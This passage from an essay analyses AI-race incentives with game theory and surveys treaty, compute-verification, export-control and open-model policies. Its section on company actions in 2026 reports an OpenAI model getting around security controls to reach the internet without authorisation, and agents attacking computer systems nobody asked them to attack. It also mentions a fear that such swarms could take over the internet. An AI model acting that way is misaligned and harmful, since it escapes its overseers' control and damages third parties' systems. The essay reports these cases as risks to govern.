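The 45 per cent figure assumes that a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race. If it were ten times worse, a loss of 100, the prisoner's dilemma would end at about an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. Two people who accept that estimate could therefore disagree about which game they are in, because they disagree about how much worse extinction is than losing the race.

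The upper limit stays at 90 per cent however bad the catastrophe is, because in this game two builders are no more dangerous than one. A party that is certain its rival will build can therefore avoid defeat by building too, without adding to the danger. Worried people can use this reasoning to justify racing, but it fails if the second project brings a risk of its own. If each project independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 100, a party that thinks p is above about 9 per cent should not build even if its rival does.

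### One confident builder

The parties may also disagree about p, the chance of catastrophe. Suppose one company puts it at 20 per cent and another at 60 per cent, with a catastrophe again costing 10. The first will build whatever the second does, because it expects 5 from building alone. The second would hold back if the first did, but it can see that the first won't, so it builds too, and both end up worse off than if neither had built. The November 2026 version of Dasdan's *The Tragedy of Productivity* gives a similar formal example, in which one party's determination to defect leaves mutual defection as the only stable outcome.

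If one builder is enough to cause a disaster, restraint is a weakest-link good. It is an unusual one because a careless AI developer endangers itself along with everybody else, but alone collects the prize if all goes well. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will underestimate the danger. If each independently has a 5 per cent chance of being confident enough to build regardless, the chance that none is that confident falls from 81 per cent with four developers to 36 per cent with twenty.

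Some harm from AI adds up the way CFC emissions do, though. Fraud and small cyberattacks cause damage across many systems, so an agreement covering only half the developers could still prevent a good part of that damage. Such an agreement would do much less to prevent a disaster that any single developer could cause.

### The case that a few people could settle it

Grace doubts that racing makes sense even for someone who distrusts the other side. In one of Grace's models, each party divides its effort between safety and speed. Unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the same chance of leaving the world stuck with something mediocre. The rival puts everything into speed and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. A party that puts everything into safety has no chance of winning, but its safety work helps the rival half as much as the rival's own would. Safety is still the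 party's best choice, because its work gets the likely winner halfway to a safe system. Grace says these models "probably aren't very good", and this result depends on the rival using the safety research. The model does show that a low chance of doom and a reckless opponent aren't enough to make racing the best choice.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, points out that four of the people who say AI is extremely dangerous also lead companies racing to build it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Grace asks what would stop these rich, powerful and clever people if they met and decided on a mutual pause, and whether they couldn't work out how to police it and win over the others they needed. One of those others is China's leader, and Grace wonders whether he is really beyond reason or incentives, or whether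 nobody has seriously tried to persuade him.

This is Olson's small group. Grace's earlier essay adds that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is well placed to propose a mutual slowdown and have it accepted. But an agreement among four executives to stop doesn't prevent a fifth from continuing, and each of them also has investors. Saying that AI is dangerous also doesn't commit anyone to a particular value of p. In the table, an executive who sincerely fears a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

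### The case that the incentives are too strong

Dasdan is much more pessimistic and lists five conditions for what the paper calls a structural tragedy:

1. Several parties decide independently.
2. Each chooses between restraint and an advantage that harms the others.
3. Taking the advantage pays whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint.
5. Agreements are hard to enforce.

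The third and fourth conditions alone guarantee that mutual defection is the only stable outcome of a single round, and Dasdan has computer-checked proofs of this. Dasdan also claimed in an earlier version of the paper to have proved that the bad outcome would last, but calls this a hypothesis in the corrected November 2026 version.

The theorem doesn't establish whether AI meets the third condition. In the table, AI meets it at 10 per cent but not at 50 per cent. Dasdan claims only that AI development has this structure if the payoffs meet the conditions, so the disagreement with Grace is mostly about what the payoffs are. Dasdan also grades problems on a "Tragedy Index", on which AI scores worse than climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs. The grades are Dasdan's own judgement, and Dasdan acknowledges that bank runs are an assurance problem. Savers are happy to leave their money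 in the bank if they expect others to do the same, and deposit insurance has largely solved the problem.

Dasdan's result for repeated games is more useful, because it shows how good monitoring would have to be. Let G be what a party gains by building while the others hold back, v what it loses in each later round if cooperation collapses, ψ the chance that the others detect it, and w the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. The threat of a collapse deters it if

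G ≤ ψvw / (1 − w).

With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, G is 7 and v is 2. If the others are certain to notice, w must be at least 0.78, compared with 0.17 in the ten-party game. The minimum rises to about 0.88 if they notice half the time and 0.97 if they notice one time in ten. The formula also assumes a next round. A catastrophe or a decisive victory would end the game, so the threat works better against a series of small advances than against a single large one.

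*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can move faster by skimping on safety. In this model, the danger can rise with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, it can also rise when teams know more about each other.

A simple example shows how the number of teams and what they know affect safety. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and 1 and chooses a safety level, which is the chance that its AI will be safe. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. Each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If the teams can see one another's skill, the most skilled team can choose a safety level only as high as its lead in skill over the runner-up, which could otherwise overtake it by cutting safety. With n teams,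 that lead averages 1/(n + 1). If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the stable outcome is for each to choose a safety level of 1/n.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any skill, even its own | Chance of disaster if every team's skill is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

The extra danger in this example comes from teams learning their own skill. A team that knows its own skill but not its rivals' chooses a safety level equal to its skill divided by n. The winner's safety then averages 1/(n + 1), so the chance of disaster is the same as when every team's skill is visible.

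Less hostility between teams would help. If each team thought a rival's safe victory was half as good as its own, a leader who could see the others' skill could take twice as much care over safety.

A company that can see its rival's skill has more reason to hurry if the rival is only a week behind, but can take more care if the rival is far behind. Openness also lets companies confirm that their rivals are keeping a promise, which gives them more reason to keep their own. But the model's teams can't make promises, so the model doesn't show that an agreement would fail.

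### Those who doubt the danger or expect it to come slowly

Some industry leaders think there is no coordination problem to solve. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that every company already has reasons, including "significant liability", to move only as fast as it safely can (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, says market forces are enough and no new laws are needed. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI developers slowed down.

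Zuckerberg's argument is reasonable for accidents that a company would have to pay for. But no company can pay more than it owns, so liability becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible disaster gets bigger.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt the race for a different reason. In November 2026 they argued that AI will be transformative, but that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

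If AI's effects arrive slowly, the first company or country to build a powerful system wins less, because its rivals have time to catch up and adapt. This makes restraint easier. If the winner took only 2 from the loser instead of 10, the prisoner's dilemma in the table would end with about an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 45 per cent. But slower effects would probably also make a catastrophe less likely, which weakens the incentive for restraint. People who expect slow change may therefore see less need for an agreement, even though they think one would be easier to reach.

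### What AI companies did in 2026

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. This suggests that it didn't want to stop alone, but it doesn't show which game the company thought it was in. A company would drop such a promise in a prisoner's dilemma, and also in an assurance problem if it expected others to carry on.

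In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field. John Schulman, one of the signatories, said the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. The statement worked a little like a strike ballot, but the signatories did not promise to stop work, and most don't decide what their companies build.

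On 12 September, the four executives Grace had named in April all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published an essay, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman and Hassabis also agreed. Grace was right that such people could reach a common position quickly, but they did not agree to the mutual pause Grace had suggested. Altman said progress would still be rapid, only slower than it could be. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) lists competition, profit and resistance from President Donald Trump among the obstacles to going further.

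The delays that followed are better evidence, because the companies gave something up by delaying. OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the field before using it in research to make later models more capable.

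In a simple prisoner's dilemma, neither company would have slowed down alone. But it was in OpenAI's own interest to fix a dangerous fault, and a company that is ahead can wait a few weeks without losing its place. Congress was also considering much harsher limits. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were probably a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. Both companies did act on their statements, but the delays are too short to show whether either would give up a serious advantage.

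The table captures only part of Amodei's view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says the right choices can make the risks "very small". Someone who puts p that low has no reason to hold back completely. But Amodei also thinks p depends on how fast companies go, because time spent on safety reduces it, whereas the table treats p as fixed.

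A slowdown can then be worthwhile for people who would never agree to stop, but they would still be tempted to cheat. Suppose that building fast carries a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, building slowly carries a 5 per cent chance, and the faster party wins. Each party gets −1.5 if both go slowly and −4 if both go fast. If only one goes fast, it gets 3 and the other gets −11. These payoffs make this another prisoner's dilemma, even though both parties want to build.

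The hardest disagreement is about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects that don't slow down will overtake them. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause first, to show China that the offer of a deal is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if China insisted on racing.

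Amodei assumes China will build dangerous AI regardless of what the others do, while Lifland thinks it might hold back if it trusted them. Neither has much evidence. Berkowitz reported in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, but public silence is weak evidence of what a government would accept in private. Lifland's plan would at least test whether China would hold back, but it would give up some of the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

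### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Companies that agree to slow down also need to agree on when, and experiments suggest that uncertainty about where the danger begins can make cooperation fail. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg with 50 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than a threshold number of chips, every player lost €15.

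When the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone expects the group to reach it exactly, every chip is needed. A player who leaves out one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 that every chip pays each player. The ten players together would gain €2 from a chip that costs €1, but no selfish player would buy it, so uncertainty about the threshold turns the assurance problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

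| Threshold | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is decisive | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | about €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | about €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | about €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | about €0.20 | 0% |

The results follow the arithmetic closely. No group avoided disaster once a chip was worth less to its buyer than it cost.

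Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning halfway through a game could help a group avoid a shared loss. They gave 240 people in Australia $40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common account. If the account ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and two-thirds of these groups learned after five rounds that the range was narrower.

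| What the group knew | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 70% |

The vaguer warning made little difference, but the precise one clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. It also seemed to help more groups reach $120, but with only ten groups in each condition, the rise from 30 to 70 per cent could be due to chance. Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132, or $22 per player, that would have made them completely safe.

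AI developers know less than these players did, because nobody has told them the range and they don't agree that a single danger point exists. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary on their essay with the same title, quotes a second principle, that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reports that the two companies agree on measuring progress but not on where the limit should be.

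AI has had something like an early warning. Amodei's September essay argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. But players in the experiment all received the same warning from a source they had no reason to doubt, whereas Zuckerberg and Huang followed the same events as Amodei and still rejected a coordinated slowdown.

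An agreed limit could give developers a definite line even if nobody knows where the real danger begins. But in the experiments, missing the threshold automatically cost every player money. A company that crossed an agreed limit on AI might suffer no immediate harm, so the other parties would have to detect the breach and penalize it themselves.

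## Which of these mechanisms could work for AI

A breach is easier to detect if the agreement limits something countable. Most proposals for an AI treaty therefore limit the computing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). More computing power generally makes a model more capable, and it comes from expensive chips that few companies can make.

### A treaty with a trigger

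*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty. Government AI safety institutes, which several countries already have, would set a threshold of computing power. Anyone training a model above it would have to let an institute look inside the model and test it at intervals. Training would continue unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk, such as losing control of the model, in which case governments would have to make the developer pause.

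Governments that disagree about the danger of AI could all sign such a treaty. One that thinks AI is safe would expect the pause never to happen, while a worried one would expect it to happen when needed. They would disagree again once they had test results to interpret.

Those results may not establish whether a model is dangerous. Britain's institute has said that its tests can't certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer questions about biology is probably no help in making a biological weapon, but one that can isn't necessarily dangerous. If ten models in every hundred were dangerous, and a test flagged nine of those ten but also a fifth of the safe ones, it would flag 27 models, 18 of them safe. A government that paused all 27 would soon face complaints, and would still have missed one dangerous model.

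Each institute would also mostly judge its own country's companies, because only it would have the clearance to look inside their models. An American institute that stopped an American company would have to trust China's institute to be as strict with Chinese companies.

The Montreal Protocol took effect only after enough countries had joined. Scholefield and colleagues say the members of an AI treaty must include the United States and China, but they don't propose a number. A threshold based on shares, like Montreal's two-thirds of world consumption, wouldn't guarantee that both join. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, about 1.1 million of them attributed to China. If the threshold were two-thirds of those chips, a treaty could therefore take effect without China. Requiring both countries to ratify before the treaty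 takes effect would solve this and let either ratify without having to restrain itself before the other does, but it would also give each a veto.

### What outsiders can see

Scientists could estimate the world's CFC-11 emissions from air samples because the gas spreads through the atmosphere. Training an AI model releases no such tracer, but the chips produce a lot of heat, and the cooling equipment is visible in satellite images.

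Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and sales figures to estimate the computing power of a large site in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units, and calculated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Water vapour and blurred fan blades suggested that buildings were running, and sales figures indicated which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the chips in operation were equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a unit, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The images can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions.

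Satellites may miss sites that use less than about 10 megawatts, roughly enough to power 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The next table compares that limit with thresholds from Scholefield and colleagues' review. The comparison assumes the chips run for 100 days at about 40 per cent of their maximum speed.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it comes from | H100s needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
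| 10²¹ | Treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil | 1, in about a month |
| 10²³ | Treaty proposal by Bilge | 29 |
| 10²⁴ | Proposal by Trager and colleagues | 290 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI's proposal; EU AI Act | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 29,000 |

Only the last of these would need a site that satellites could reliably find. Better algorithms make the problem worse, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 3,200 in two years. The treaty would have to lower its threshold to keep up, and smaller sites are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail.

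Business records can help with that search. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. It had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent, but it had looked only for large sites. Apart from China's share, about 3.4 million chips belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. If 1 per cent of those were as fast as H100s and hidden in one place, they could exceed even the highest threshold in the table.

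Data centres that a government has declared pose a different problem, because inspectors must check what the chips are doing without exposing company secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a kind of accounting similar to the way nuclear inspectors audit plutonium. Sensors such as power meters would estimate how much computing a site had done. The company would declare its jobs, and inspectors would rerun samples of them on computers that both sides trusted. If the site had done 100 units of work and the declared jobs explained only 70, the company would have to account for the other 30.

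Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they think cheaters could probably defeat the devices until engineers have done much more work on them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a company might also disguise a forbidden job as a permitted one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going into and out of a group of chips, but it deliberately does not address undeclared chips.

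Inspectors could visit data centres now, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests protecting trade secrets by letting inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. This could work well against large-scale cheating. If a company had tampered with 1 per cent of its racks, a random check of 300 racks would find at least one of those about 95 per cent of the time.

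Governments may still refuse to admit inspectors, as the Soviet Union long did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would therefore also have the United States and China check on each other with their own intelligence services. It borrows the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's rule against interfering with the other side's satellites.

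People who work on a secret project can also report it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that whistleblower protection and staff interviews could be ready within a year. If each of 200 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 87 per cent. But the Soviet germ weapons programme had a huge staff and stayed largely hidden for years. The chance of a report is lower when fear keeps colleagues silent together, or when a cheat chooses loyal staff.

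### Denying chips to outsiders

Advanced AI chips are much harder to make than CFCs, so a ban on selling them to countries outside a treaty could hurt those countries more than the ban on CFC sales did. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the supply chain is unusually concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they need. A few governments could therefore cut off supplies or track each new chip from the factory.

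The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the *South China Morning Post*, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, wherever it is, will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other places. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences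 for many chip sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers might pass the chips on.

China's main alternative is Huawei. By the end of March 2026 it had sold about 1.5 million of the two chips used at the Inner Mongolia site, by Cottier and Bye's figures, and it should make another 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. But Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that this year's best Huawei chip has half the computing power of the H100. Nvidia will make about four times as many chips, most of them far faster, so it will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

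Access to foreign chips will probably remain valuable to China for several years, but it is unclear whether controls designed to keep a rival behind could also give it a reason to join a treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, a non-member could escape the trade bans by meeting the same limits as members. The American rule instead depends on where a customer's headquarters are, so a Chinese company that stopped training large models would still need a licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from evading existing controls (BIS (2026)).

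American controls on chip exports also change with the country's commercial interests. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that sales of Nvidia's H200 to China would be refused with case-by-case review. The official in charge said such sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to BIS. China has little reason to believe that restraint on AI would earn it more chips.

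The United States could use its chip export controls to encourage countries to join a treaty, but it would have to accept limits itself and offer chips to any country that accepted the same limits and inspections. The offer could appeal to China, which has much less computing power. But a country could leave the treaty and keep the chips. The United States could guard against this by sending the chips in stages to monitored data centres and designing them to stop working without regular authorisation. China probably wouldn't want to depend on chips that the United States could turn off, so both countries would probably need some control over the authorisations, including those for America's own chips.

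Denying chips is also more useful as a threat than as a permanent policy. The longer the controls last, the more China invests in Huawei and the less it would gain from having them lifted.

### Sharing the benefits

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund could calculate the extra cost of an ozone-safe factory, but it is much harder to put a price on an AI system that a country decides not to build.

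Small incentives could be enough to persuade most countries to join an agreement, because they couldn't build the most powerful models anyway. Scholefield and colleagues discuss offering them AI technology, a share in a joint research laboratory or access to members' markets. Giving 50 countries the use of 1,000 advanced chips each would take 50,000 chips, about 0.25 per cent of the world's stock. The chips would need to stay in monitored data centres, since 1,000 of them could pass several of the proposed thresholds within 100 days.

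The countries and companies that lead in AI are the obvious ones to pay. They would have some selfish reason to do so, since countries that receive cheap access to their systems may become customers. The free-rider problem would therefore be milder than it was for the Fund, but each company would still prefer that its rivals pay for any benefits it couldn't turn into sales.

Payments can't solve the problem between the United States and China as easily. In the earlier AI game with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, each side gains 7 by building while the other holds back. If one side paid the other 7 to hold back, it would still be tempted to build and could ask for 7 in return, so the payments would cancel out. It would work better for each side to leave a deposit worth more than 7 with a third party and lose it if inspectors caught it building. Holding back would then be worthwhile if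 the other side did too. But it is hard to imagine what a superpower would hand over that was worth as much as winning the race, or whom both sides would trust to keep it.

### How to leave

A government may be more willing to sign an agreement it can leave, but other governments then have less reason to rely on it. Finke compared the exit terms of earlier agreements on weapons and the environment. The terms mostly set out how a single dissatisfied member could withdraw, and none included a test for deciding that the danger had passed and the limits could end.

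Notice periods give other members time to respond, but they do little to make membership worth keeping and haven't stopped determined governments from leaving treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it a day before it would have taken effect, and claimed in 2003 that it had only one day left to wait. The United States gave Russia the required six months' notice before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Japan's notice under the Washington Naval Treaty ended the limits for all five members. By contrast, no country has left the Montreal Protocol, although a year's notice is enough.

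For AI, Finke recommends a five-year limit on computing power, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could leave early after an extraordinary event by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest builders have completed a large AI data centre in about that time, so if a country outside the treaty began building one, members could resume training before it overtook them. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up.

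Finke acknowledges that, with a fixed end date, companies could spend the fifth year preparing to race as soon as the limit ended, like players who know which round is the last. A government that wanted to race could also reject every proposed condition.

Good conditions for relaxing a treaty's limit would be hard to write. Finke describes an AI safeguard that testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to defeat. None of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limit because of the first result would have done so too early.

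### Can rival companies agree to slow down?

Companies could act sooner than governments, but competition law is an obstacle. On 18 September 2026, six days after the heads of four leading AI companies endorsed a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers called the executives' public support for a slowdown an illegal agreement among competitors.

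American law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. An AI company may still decide on its own to slow down, even if it expects the others to follow, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement. Subscribers who sued would therefore need evidence that the companies' executives had agreed to slow down. If they had, safety might be a weak defence. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings.

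Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Most experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Companies could misuse an antitrust waiver. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case that year. AI companies could similarly use safety talks to protect their profits or keep out new competitors. But if the companies face an assurance problem, current antitrust law discourages the communication that would help them most.

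A narrow antitrust waiver could safely cover test results and reports of accidents. It would probably not be enough for a real slowdown, because companies would have to discuss when to train and release new models, as a cartel would. Guidance from regulators would have the same limitation. A law that imposed one limit on every company would avoid the problem, because companies would only have to obey it. Neither a law nor a waiver in the United States would bind companies in China.

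### What AI workers have done together

AI researchers are hard to replace, so they may have more power than most strikers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, for example, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. The job offer made leaving less risky, and the public letter let everyone see how many colleagues had signed. But the employees also had a financial interest in the outcome, because they would soon be able to sell shares at a high price, so their success doesn't show that they would act together to slow their company down.

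Google's employees came closer to that in 2018. Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise. When a smaller group held sit-ins in 2024 over a contract with the Israeli government, Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract.

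The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 had one advantage over the Maven protesters because they worked for several competing companies. The executives endorsed a slower pace about two months later, but Amodei gave other reasons, so the statement's influence is hard to judge.

A stronger version would be a conditional pledge. Staff could promise to stop work on a particular kind of training once, say, 60 per cent of the researchers at every leading company had made the same promise. Nobody would have to act alone, and no company would lose ground to the others. But many researchers own shares in their employers, and American labour law protects strikes over pay and conditions much more clearly than strikes over what a company makes. Researchers in China would also have to join, or the pledge would slow only one side. A walkout will also stop less research as AI does more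 of it.

### Why open models make restraint harder

Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. They have many of the same reasons as people who write open-source software. A good release improves a company's reputation and helps it recruit. A company that sells chips or cloud services gains customers when people use them to run free models. A company that is behind its rivals can weaken them by giving away what they sell.

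These rewards work well when the aim is to supply something useful, because a single good release can serve the whole world. But a single release can also defeat a treaty that restricts a dangerous ability, even if the developer intends no harm. If ten developers could each build a model with that ability, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 65 per cent.

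The freedom to alter open software is a weakness when the software is an AI model, because users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect companies to publish highly capable models if governments regulate AI only lightly. They think this would greatly increase the danger from people who want to make biological weapons, and they doubt that better defences could keep up.

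Open models also have benefits. Independent researchers can study them, and they make it harder for a few companies to control the technology. They have usually been less capable than the best closed models, so governments get some time to learn what an ability can do before everyone has it. A treaty could keep most of these benefits by banning only the release of models above a certain level of danger, though it would depend on the same uncertain tests as the conditional treaty.

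Each release of a downloadable model also makes a limit on computing power harder to enforce. Adding a new skill to the model takes only a small fraction of the chips used to train it, and satellites miss computing sites that small.
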